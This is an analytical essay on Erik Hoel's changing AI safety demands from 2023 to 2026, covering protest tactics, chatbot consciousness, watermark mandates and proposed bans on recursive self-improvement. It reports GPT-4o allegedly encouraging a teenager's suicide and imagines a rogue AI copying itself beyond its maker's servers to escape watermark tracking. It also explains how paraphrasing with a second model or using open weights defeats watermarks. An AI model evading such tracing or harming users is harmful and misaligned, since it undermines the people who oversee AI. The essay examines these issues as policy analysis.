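Scott Alexander had argued against this approach in August 2022, six months before Hoel's Bing essay. His "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" begins with the same comparison to oil companies. He imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one community and go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like this because people worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the biggest safety teams. His readers kept asking why the movement did not turn hostile, as environmentalists had, but Alexander thought the argument for doing so was "pretty slim".

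Alexander thought such pressure would slow the most careful companies and let the others take the lead, much as Hoel's reader expected shaming to drive out cautious researchers first. He asked whether readers would rather have OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He also thought the AI safety movement could lose the support of the laboratories, which paid for safety research and gave safety researchers access to their latest models. Most AI researchers outside the movement were neutral or friendly towards it, but they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

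The argument depends heavily on the dates, which Alexander admitted he had made up. He conceded that the real gap might be thirty years, long enough for alignment research to change completely. The argument also depends on the leading company being much more careful than the next one. If that company is only slightly more careful, even a four-year delay could be worthwhile.

Alexander did not consider how the alliance made the movement less candid. In *What just happened?*, a member of the alignment community describes having voted down a critical post, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI, and being "viscerally horrified" to rediscover this. The same writer argues that the laboratories twisted the idea of alignment research towards making their models more capable. One person's memory proves little about a whole field, but this one is an example of the politeness that Hoel had complained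 about.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises a later essay in which Alexander argued that America had about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. This weakens the China objection to modest regulation, but it helps Hoel less, because slowing research as much as Hoel wanted would cost far more than 2 per cent.

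Hoel and Alexander disagreed less about regulation than about how to treat the AI companies. Like Hoel, Alexander ruled out violence, and despite his libertarian views he was willing to support rules that would let three big companies research AGI very slowly. He wanted the companies to help write those rules, but Hoel did not trust them to do so.

### What disruptive protest does to a movement

Alexander's fear that hostility would drive away the movement's friends resembles an old dispute about protest. A radical flank, the part of a movement that uses extreme tactics, might make the moderates look reasonable by contrast or make the whole movement look unreasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate.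 A radical flank raised support for the moderate faction.

Researchers studied a real protest in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil, the group behind the soup protest, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. They surveyed 1,415 members of the public before and after. According to *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group (p = 0.004), and with identifying more closely with it (p = 0.007). A p-value of 0.004 means that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about four times in a thousand. The influence could still run the other way, since people who were already warming to environmental causes may have been more likely to notice the protests. The experiments avoid that problem but measure what people say in an artificial setting, so the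 two kinds of evidence are stronger together.

Neither shows that disruption changes policy. Support for climate policies also rose between the two M25 surveys, but the researchers attributed that largely to coverage of the COP27 climate summit, held at the same time. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, which combined media analysis with opinion surveys, found that the group won a lot of media attention but had limited success beyond that. One of the M25 researchers was more hopeful in Big Issue, citing Google Trends data showing that searches for "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" rose by 2,000 per cent in 2019 and spiked around major acts of civil disobedience.

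Throwing soup, then, probably gets attention and may send supporters to more moderate groups. Hoel made the stronger claim that panic and outrage lead to global collective action. Moderate groups also benefit only if people have heard of them. Friends of the Earth was half a century old, but in February 2023 few people outside the technology world could have named an AI safety organisation. The pause letter, a month later, at least gave the public a moderate demand to support.

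Protests against AI companies have so far been small. Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause AGI development until safety rules and regulation were in place, but the company did not pause. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* credits the pause letter with prompting discussion of regulation and safety audits.

*Dream machine* (2026) dismisses the backlash as the work of a loud minority. It cites Stanford's AI Index for 2025, in which 55 per cent of people across 26 countries thought AI products did more good than harm, up from 52 per cent in 2022. In a 2024 YouGov poll across 17 markets, nearly a third of consumers felt more positive about generative AI than a year before, and 22 per cent felt more negative. These figures are evidence against the general revulsion Hoel wanted in 2021. But people can like a product and still fear its successors, and many of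 the two in three American adults who opposed building superintelligence before it was proved safe must have been happy users of AI products.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI 185 Preference Cascade* describes a sharp change of mood in September 2026 among people who follow AI closely, who were finally admitting that they thought AI might well kill everyone. In a preference cascade, people voice an opinion they had kept to themselves once they hear others doing so. Mowshowitz thought the cascade became an avalanche when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and raised the alarm. This is one observer's impression, but it supports Hoel's belief that open alarm spreads. It also lends some support to Alexander's position, since Coxon had worked inside an AI lab.

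### Whether the chatbot is conscious

In 2023 Hoel saw doubts about whether chatbots were sentient as another source of outrage and oversight. He asked how anyone could be sure that Microsoft was not killing a conscious being each time a chat window closed. He pointed out that many Americans object to aborting a ten-day-old fetus that has no brain, and wondered whether they would accept a possibly sentient network going through a thousand births and deaths a minute for profit: "What if it has a 5% chance of sentience? 1%? What's your cutoff?" He was open about the political use of this doubt, but it seems to have been sincere, since he wrote that even with a doctorate on consciousness he was uncomfortable with how Microsoft was using its chatbot Sydney.

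Two years later, Hoel took a very different position. Anthropic announced on 15 August 2025 that its chatbot Claude could end conversations that appeared to distress it (Goldstein and Lederman 2025, *Claude's Right to Die?*). In *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious*, Hoel (2025) objected to such "exit rights". He knew people who had lost their grip on reality after long exchanges with chatbots, mostly about the machine's supposed awakening, and he feared that treating chatbots as conscious would produce more cases like these. He also thought that companies selling friendly or romantic chatbots would profit enormously if customers believed the chatbots were conscious.

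Hoel also considered the harm trivial. The worst conversations already break the companies' terms of service. The other conversations included a role play about a six-month-old tuna sandwich and a request for a picture of a bee. In tests, models quit between 0.06 and 7 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. Hoel still wanted scientists to test AI for consciousness.

Eleos' *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights* replied that Hoel had misread his opponents. Eleos, which works on AI welfare, supports an exit feature even if today's systems probably cannot suffer, because it is easy to implement, serves other purposes and keeps options open. That answers the charge of gullibility but not Hoel's worry about users, who may not see the feature as only a precaution. Goldstein and Lederman also criticized the policy, but on the grounds that if Claude does matter morally, ending a chat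 could be akin to unintended suicide.

Hoel went further in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, first posted in December 2025, and gave a plainer version in *Don't dethrone consciousness!* in June 2026. Both apply his substitution argument to chatbots. A neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any relation between inputs and outputs, so in principle a very shallow network that works almost like a lookup table could replace the chatbot and give the same answers. If a theory classes only the chatbot as conscious, no behavioural evidence can support the distinction. If it classes both as conscious, it depends on behaviour alone and explains nothing about what happens inside. Hoel concluded that no theory that is both testable and informative could class today's chatbots as conscious. He applied this only to fixed, deployed models and left open whether some other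 AI might be conscious.

*Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* answers its title with "Nope" and argues that Hoel's proof works only if one first rejects illusionism, which treats consciousness as commonly understood as an illusion, and interactionist dualism, which holds that a non-physical mind acts on the body. A simpler problem is that an argument about which theories scientists can test limits only what they can establish, and a chatbot could in principle be conscious even if no testable theory showed it. Hoel allowed that some very strange, metaphysical theory might still apply. In April 2026, four months after his disproof, he wrote in *We Consciousness Researchers Have Failed You* that scientists could not tell a student in love with a chatbot that it was lying about loving him back.

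Hoel has become more confident. He says he was once willing to believe that even a photodiode was conscious, and that later work on whether theories of consciousness can be falsified, some of it his own, changed his view. But he had published the substitution argument in 2021, so he already had his main argument when he encountered Sydney. The market had changed at least as much as the science. In 2023, uncertainty about whether chatbots were sentient embarrassed Microsoft, but by 2025 it was helping companies sell companionship. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, users who were attached to it protested. The Bing petition had warned that profit would stop companies from turning an AI off, and now customers' attachment was stopping them too.

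Hoel's campaign does not need the claim, because the danger of a rival intelligence and the question of who should decide do not depend on whether the machine feels anything. Harm to users is also a better source of public anger than machine consciousness. His 2025 essay describes a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who killed himself after GPT-4o allegedly encouraged him. His June 2026 essay reports that only 23 per cent of people think chatbots are probably conscious, while 72 per cent think chickens probably are.

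The 2021 essay is weakened more, because its taboo was partly against creating a conscious slave. By 2026 Hoel objected instead that AI moves the running of civilisation from conscious beings to unconscious ones. But he also conceded that readers might not find his disproof completely sound, so his own question about a 1 per cent chance still applies to him. He could answer that a small chance of suffering is a reason not to build such systems, whereas an exit button lets a company go on selling them. He came close to saying so in April 2026, when he wrote that if AIs are or will soon be conscious, society must give them rights or "choose to restrict what kinds of minds we create".

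## What he asked of governments from 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Hoel wanted governments to help slow AI research. In 2024 he asked for a law to deal with the text, pictures and videos that AI was already producing. In September 2026 he first called for an outright ban on a kind of frontier research.

### AI output as pollution

*Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI*, which Hoel published in The Intrinsic Perspective in 2024, begins with "workbooks" he found on Amazon for a nonfiction book he had recently brought out. Someone had apparently made them by feeding the manuscript to an AI. They sold for $9.99 and cost a few cents to produce, so a single careless buyer made the scam profitable. Sports Illustrated had published articles under the names of writers who did not exist, including one who warned readers that volleyball is tricky to get into "without an actual ball to practice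 with".

He was angriest about videos for toddlers. One channel had made $1.2 million from AI-generated "educational" content, and another, which he said took him a minute to find, had 11.7 million subscribers. He wondered whether stories made by people contain "cognitive micro-nutrients" that a growing mind needs, such as coherent plots, but admitted that no one knows. His examples show that there was a lot of this material and that it made money, but not that it harmed any children.

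The pollution analogy comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who described the tragedy of the commons in 1968. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river saves the whole cost of cleaning the waste but suffers only a small part of the damage. Every other owner faces the same choice, so the river gets filthy even though nobody wanted that. Hoel thought a publisher who posts machine-written articles is in the same position, because the publisher keeps the advertising money while everyone gets a worse internet.

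When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it listed dangers such as fake news, impersonation and phishing. Hoel argued that the company had worried about bad actors when it should have worried about ordinary users, who can cause harm without malice. In his view, a company that missed this would probably also miss the side effects of more intelligent models.

His remedy was "a Clean Internet Act", an equivalent of the Clean Air Act. He did not say what the law would contain, and it is hard to see what it could have contained. Regulators can measure sulphur dioxide and set a limit, but there is no comparable unit for bad writing, and people were filling the web with junk long before chatbots. An American law that capped the amount of machine-written text would also run into the constitutional protection of speech. If, as Hoel wrote in the same essay, nobody can reliably detect AI output, inspectors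 could not tell who was breaking the law.

The New York Times published Hoel's essay "A.I.-Generated Garbage Is Polluting Our Culture" on 29 March 2024. The consultant Dennis McDonald (2024), in *Here Comes the Anti-AI Butlerian Jihad!*, found much of it disturbing and said he could not always tell whether strangers who wrote to him on LinkedIn were real. But he feared that a backlash would lead people to reject useful AI tools too, and he suggested that people should make clear when they use AI. In May, Hoel appeared on WBUR's *How AI is polluting our culture* (2024). The host described a company whose children's apps had 400 million downloads and whose AI-generated videos drew millions of views within weeks.

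In *Stop speedrunning to a dystopia*, from January 2025, Hoel asked for more satire and cultural criticism, and made no demand of government. He complained about Meta filling Facebook and Instagram with bots, and about Netflix making shows simple enough to follow without watching. His one encouraging example was that Meta withdrew its bots after a public outcry, though he expected them to return.

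### The executive order on watermarks

Later that month Hoel made his most detailed policy proposal, in *The executive order Trump should sign*. President Trump had just repealed Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, and Hoel suggested a replacement that would require companies to watermark their models' output. Hoel described Biden's order as mostly about civil rights and privacy, but it had also included plans for standard watermarking rules, as Kelly (2023) reported in *Watermarks aren’t the silver bullet for AI misinformation*. Hoel was therefore asking Trump to restore part of the repealed order in a stronger form.

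He gave four reasons:

- Students could no longer pass off AI work as their own so easily, and degrees would keep their value.
- Forums where people write anonymously could survive, because their owners could find the bots.
- Political parties and foreign governments could not secretly use bots to sway elections.
- An AI agent that got loose online would leave a statistical trace.

He thought the policy had "high upside and zero downside", because it did not tell companies how to build AI or what political views the AI should express. The mandate would apply to models above a certain size or capability. Anyone could send a suspicious text to a service that ran every company's detector.

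The mandate would require all the companies to watermark their output at once, which would also solve a problem Hoel had raised in the pollution essay. If only one company does it, customers who want to cheat or spam go to another, so no company wants to be first. Hoel accused the companies of holding back for this reason, though he gave Google credit for watermarking its Gemini models in October 2024.

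A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from several plausible ones, and a watermark slightly biases those choices. Suppose the model has written "The morning was", and "cold" and "chilly" are about equally likely to come next. A secret rule uses the previous word to split the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. After "was", "chilly" is in the favoured half, so the model becomes a little more likely to choose it. A reader doesn't notice, because either word fits. The rule splits the vocabulary again after each new word.

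The detector uses the rule to count the favoured words in a text. A human author who has never seen the rule should use about 100 of them in 200 words, give or take about seven. A watermarked text of that length might have 140, a number the human author would reach by chance less than once in 100 million times. This is much stronger evidence than ordinary AI detectors provide, since they rely on style and, as Hoel complained, falsely accuse too many people.

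In a 20-word comment with the same proportion of favoured words, 14 out of 20, however, luck alone would produce the result about 6 per cent of the time. So the method works well for a student's essay but poorly for the short posts that bots might use to flood an election. One reader of The Intrinsic Perspective who defended watermarks likewise thought OpenAI could build a good one "especially for larger outputs". A forum could test many posts from one account together, but a spammer could get around this by opening more accounts.

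### Paraphrase and open models

Anyone can weaken such a signal by having another AI rewrite the text. If the rewriting replaces three quarters of the word choices in the 200-word example, the count of favoured words drops from 140 to about 110. A human author would reach that count about one time in eleven, so the detector couldn't reliably identify the text as AI-written.

Hoel answered that most students would not bother to run a second model on their own computers, and that spammers would have to pay for twice the computing. He also cited SemaMark, a 2024 method that he credited to Baidu, in which the rule depends on the meaning of the preceding text rather than its exact words. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so more of the signal survives. He expected an arms race that the companies would usually win, and said he "wouldn't want to be in a watermark-off with OpenAI", but he allowed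 that somebody might eventually defeat any given method.

The first answer is convincing about lazy cheats. The second claims too much, because resisting the paraphrases that researchers tried doesn't prove resistance to someone who can keep editing until the text passes. Hoel's checking service would make this easier by letting that person test each version.

Open-weight models are harder to watermark reliably. Hoel pointed out that their developers could use watermarking methods for free, but the software running the model adds this kind of watermark as the model chooses words, so anyone who downloads the model can switch it off. Developers can try to train the model to produce the watermark itself, but further training may remove it. This also undermines the hope of using watermarks to track a rogue AI, which would leave them while running on its maker's servers but might not after copying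 itself elsewhere.

Some of Hoel's readers preferred the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry project that attaches a record of origin to pictures and other files. One called it "a reputational solution", because honest publishers would want to prove where their material came from. Hoel objected that websites often strip out this metadata when someone uploads a file. He was right about that, but people who want to prove that a photograph is genuine have a reason to keep the record, whereas anyone hiding their use of AI has every reason to remove a watermark. The case for watermarks is stronger for written text, because no camera can record its origin.

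Hoel's choice of an executive order has a legal weakness. Such an order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only where Congress has given the president that power, and Hoel named no law that did so. He preferred an order because he thought California's politicians listened too closely to their local industry. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that Hoel supported, after Google, Meta and OpenAI worked against it.

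### What the law requires now

The European Union has come closest to what he wanted. Its AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can detect it as artificial, as far as that is technically feasible. The Act does not prescribe a method, so it does not require the statistical watermark Hoel had in mind. California's AI Transparency Act requires makers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in the output and give the public a free detection tool. It does not cover text, so it does not address Hoel's first reason for wanting watermarks, which was students using AI to write essays. Both laws set August 2026 as the starting date.

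Hoel had called another California bill, AB-3211, "utterly toothless" because it required only metadata. He wrote that the state was still considering it, but it had lapsed when the 2024 legislative session ended.

No federal watermark mandate followed Hoel's essay. Trump instead pushed against "cumbersome state AI laws", and in 2026 Newsom issued his own order, according to RightsTech's *CA’s Newsom Issues AI Executive Order After Trump Push* (2026). Newsom's order calls for guidance on how state agencies should watermark AI-generated or "significantly manipulated" images and video. RightsTech also asked how to treat the growing amount of work that people make partly with AI, which Hoel's claim of "zero downside" doesn't address. A watermark that shows a model chose many of the words can't show whether the writer used the model to cheat or to correct their English, a use that Hoel accepts.

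### From a plateau to a ban

While he was making these modest demands, Hoel thought that AI was no longer improving very fast. A July 2024 headline in The Intrinsic Perspective reads "GPT-5 delay means no intelligence explosion". Soon afterwards he published "All the existential risk, none of the economic impact. That's a shitty trade", and late that year "AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level". When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, he called its debut "slop".

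Later results showed that the plateau claim was wrong. OpenAI's models solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and in May 2026 Hoel published an essay about this with the phrase "100% pure human copium" in its subtitle. "Copium" is slang for the excuses people comfort themselves with when they are losing. In September, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was a bigger improvement than Anthropic's latest release, which he also thought was very good.

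Hoel's demands broadly tracked how fast he thought AI was advancing. He wanted research slowed when Microsoft's chatbot Sydney alarmed him in 2023, asked for watermarks on AI output when he thought the technology had stalled, and called for a ban once it was plainly advancing again. The timing suggests that his view of progress shaped his demands, but he was also looking for something a Republican president might sign when he proposed watermarks, and he presented them as a "massive win for AI safety".

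The sequence fits poorly with his complaint about a bad trade. If AI brought a danger of extinction and no economic benefit, slowing it would have sacrificed almost nothing, and 2024 was the best time to insist on it. By 2026 the technology could do much more, so a ban would sacrifice more benefits but also, if he was right about the danger, prevent more harm.

On 15 September 2026 he published "Humanity's Flight 93 Moment", subtitled "It's time to ban smart machines making smarter machines". The title refers to the airliner whose passengers fought their hijackers on 11 September 2001. Everyone on board died, but the hijackers never reached their target. Applied to AI policy, the comparison implies that people have very little time left, that those in control cannot be trusted, and that even a desperate intervention is better than doing nothing.

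The ban is aimed at recursive self-improvement, which Hoel had thought possible in 2023 but had declined to rest his case on. By the summer of 2026 many of the people building AI were worried about it too. The July letter from laboratory staff, reproduced in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Its signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists and co-founders at several laboratories. They wanted the American government to help pace the process that Hoel wanted to ban.

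### The bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the week before Hoel's essay appeared. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that a bill in the United Kingdom had the same aim. The American bill, which has not become law, is much broader than Hoel's slogan. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. Hoel had asked for something very close to this two months earlier, although nothing indicates that Casar got the idea from him.

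Other members of Congress proposed intervening after something has gone wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the summer of 2026, would require large providers to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supported it but noted that the maximum fine, about $20 million a day, might be cheaper for a company than switching off its product. The bill also would not cover open-weight models that people run themselves. A kill switch is useful against a system that misbehaves on its owner's servers, but it does not address Hoel's fear of a process that produces something nobody can switch off. Preventing that requires a rule that applies before the model exists.

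### Defining the banned activity

Critics have made two seemingly contradictory objections to a ban on superintelligence. Del Schlangen argued in Reason that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would forbid. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, says, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Both can be true, since the precursor traits may exist while superintelligence does not. But the second objection is weak as a general rule, because many governments banned human cloning, one of the precedents cited in the pause letter, before anyone had managed it.

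Hoel's version avoids that complaint by banning an activity instead of an end product, but it is more vulnerable to Schlangen's. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write their code, and models already help produce later models' training data. Read literally, a ban on smart machines making smarter machines would cover much of this. To make such a law workable, legislators would have to specify how much of the work a machine may do.

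Lawmakers could require a person to design and approve every experiment, but tired employees can approve whatever the machine suggests. A limit on the computing power used in training, which the Future of Life Institute had proposed for the 2023 pause, is easier to check, but an AI that discovers a more efficient training method could produce a smarter successor without using more computing. The most promising line is probably between AI that carries out tasks a researcher has set and AI that runs the whole cycle, from choosing the experiments to training the next model. Companies would still argue about cases near the line, as they do with most regulations, but a company that had handed the whole cycle to AI would clearly have crossed it.

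In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that there is anything to ban. He regards self-improving AI as a story that futurists have been "peddling" since the 1960s, and thinks superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many technical innovations away. If he is right, a narrow ban would do little good but also little damage. His argument is stronger against a broad ban, which would restrict useful software to prevent something that was never going to happen.

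### Foreign laboratories and lost research

An American ban would not bind a Chinese company. Losing a race is a bigger worry here than it was with the six-month pause, because a country that automated its AI research while others abstained might gain a lead of much more than six months. Hoel had earlier answered that nobody wins a race to something uncontrollable, but that helps only if the rival government believes it too.

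A government would also have to believe that others were complying. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its size and electricity use, but it is much harder to establish what the chips inside are doing, since the same machines can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and design a new model in the afternoon. A treaty would need access to company records or some means of monitoring the chips themselves. The laboratories' own staff conceded that the existing tools for pacing AI were inadequate when they asked for help developing them. That is a reason to start on the tools at once. It also means that a ban enacted tomorrow would depend largely on trust and whistleblowers, which might be enough within the United States but not between the United States and China.

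A ban also has drawbacks at home. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) argues for regulation and better security instead of a ban. How much research a country would lose depends on which ban it chose. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could hold back advanced models that would help with medicine or mathematics. If a country banned only self-improvement, scientists could still use existing models in both fields, and human researchers could still build better ones, though more slowly.

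The most awkward loss would be in safety research. An AI that looks for ways to make its successor more honest is also, in a sense, a machine making a better machine, and its experiments may be hard to tell apart from work on raw capability. If safety research were exempt, every laboratory would have a reason to describe its work as safety research. Without an exemption, people would have to do alignment research at human speed. That is acceptable if the ban holds AI development to human speed everywhere, but if some laboratories evade it, those that obey will fall behind in safety as well as capability.
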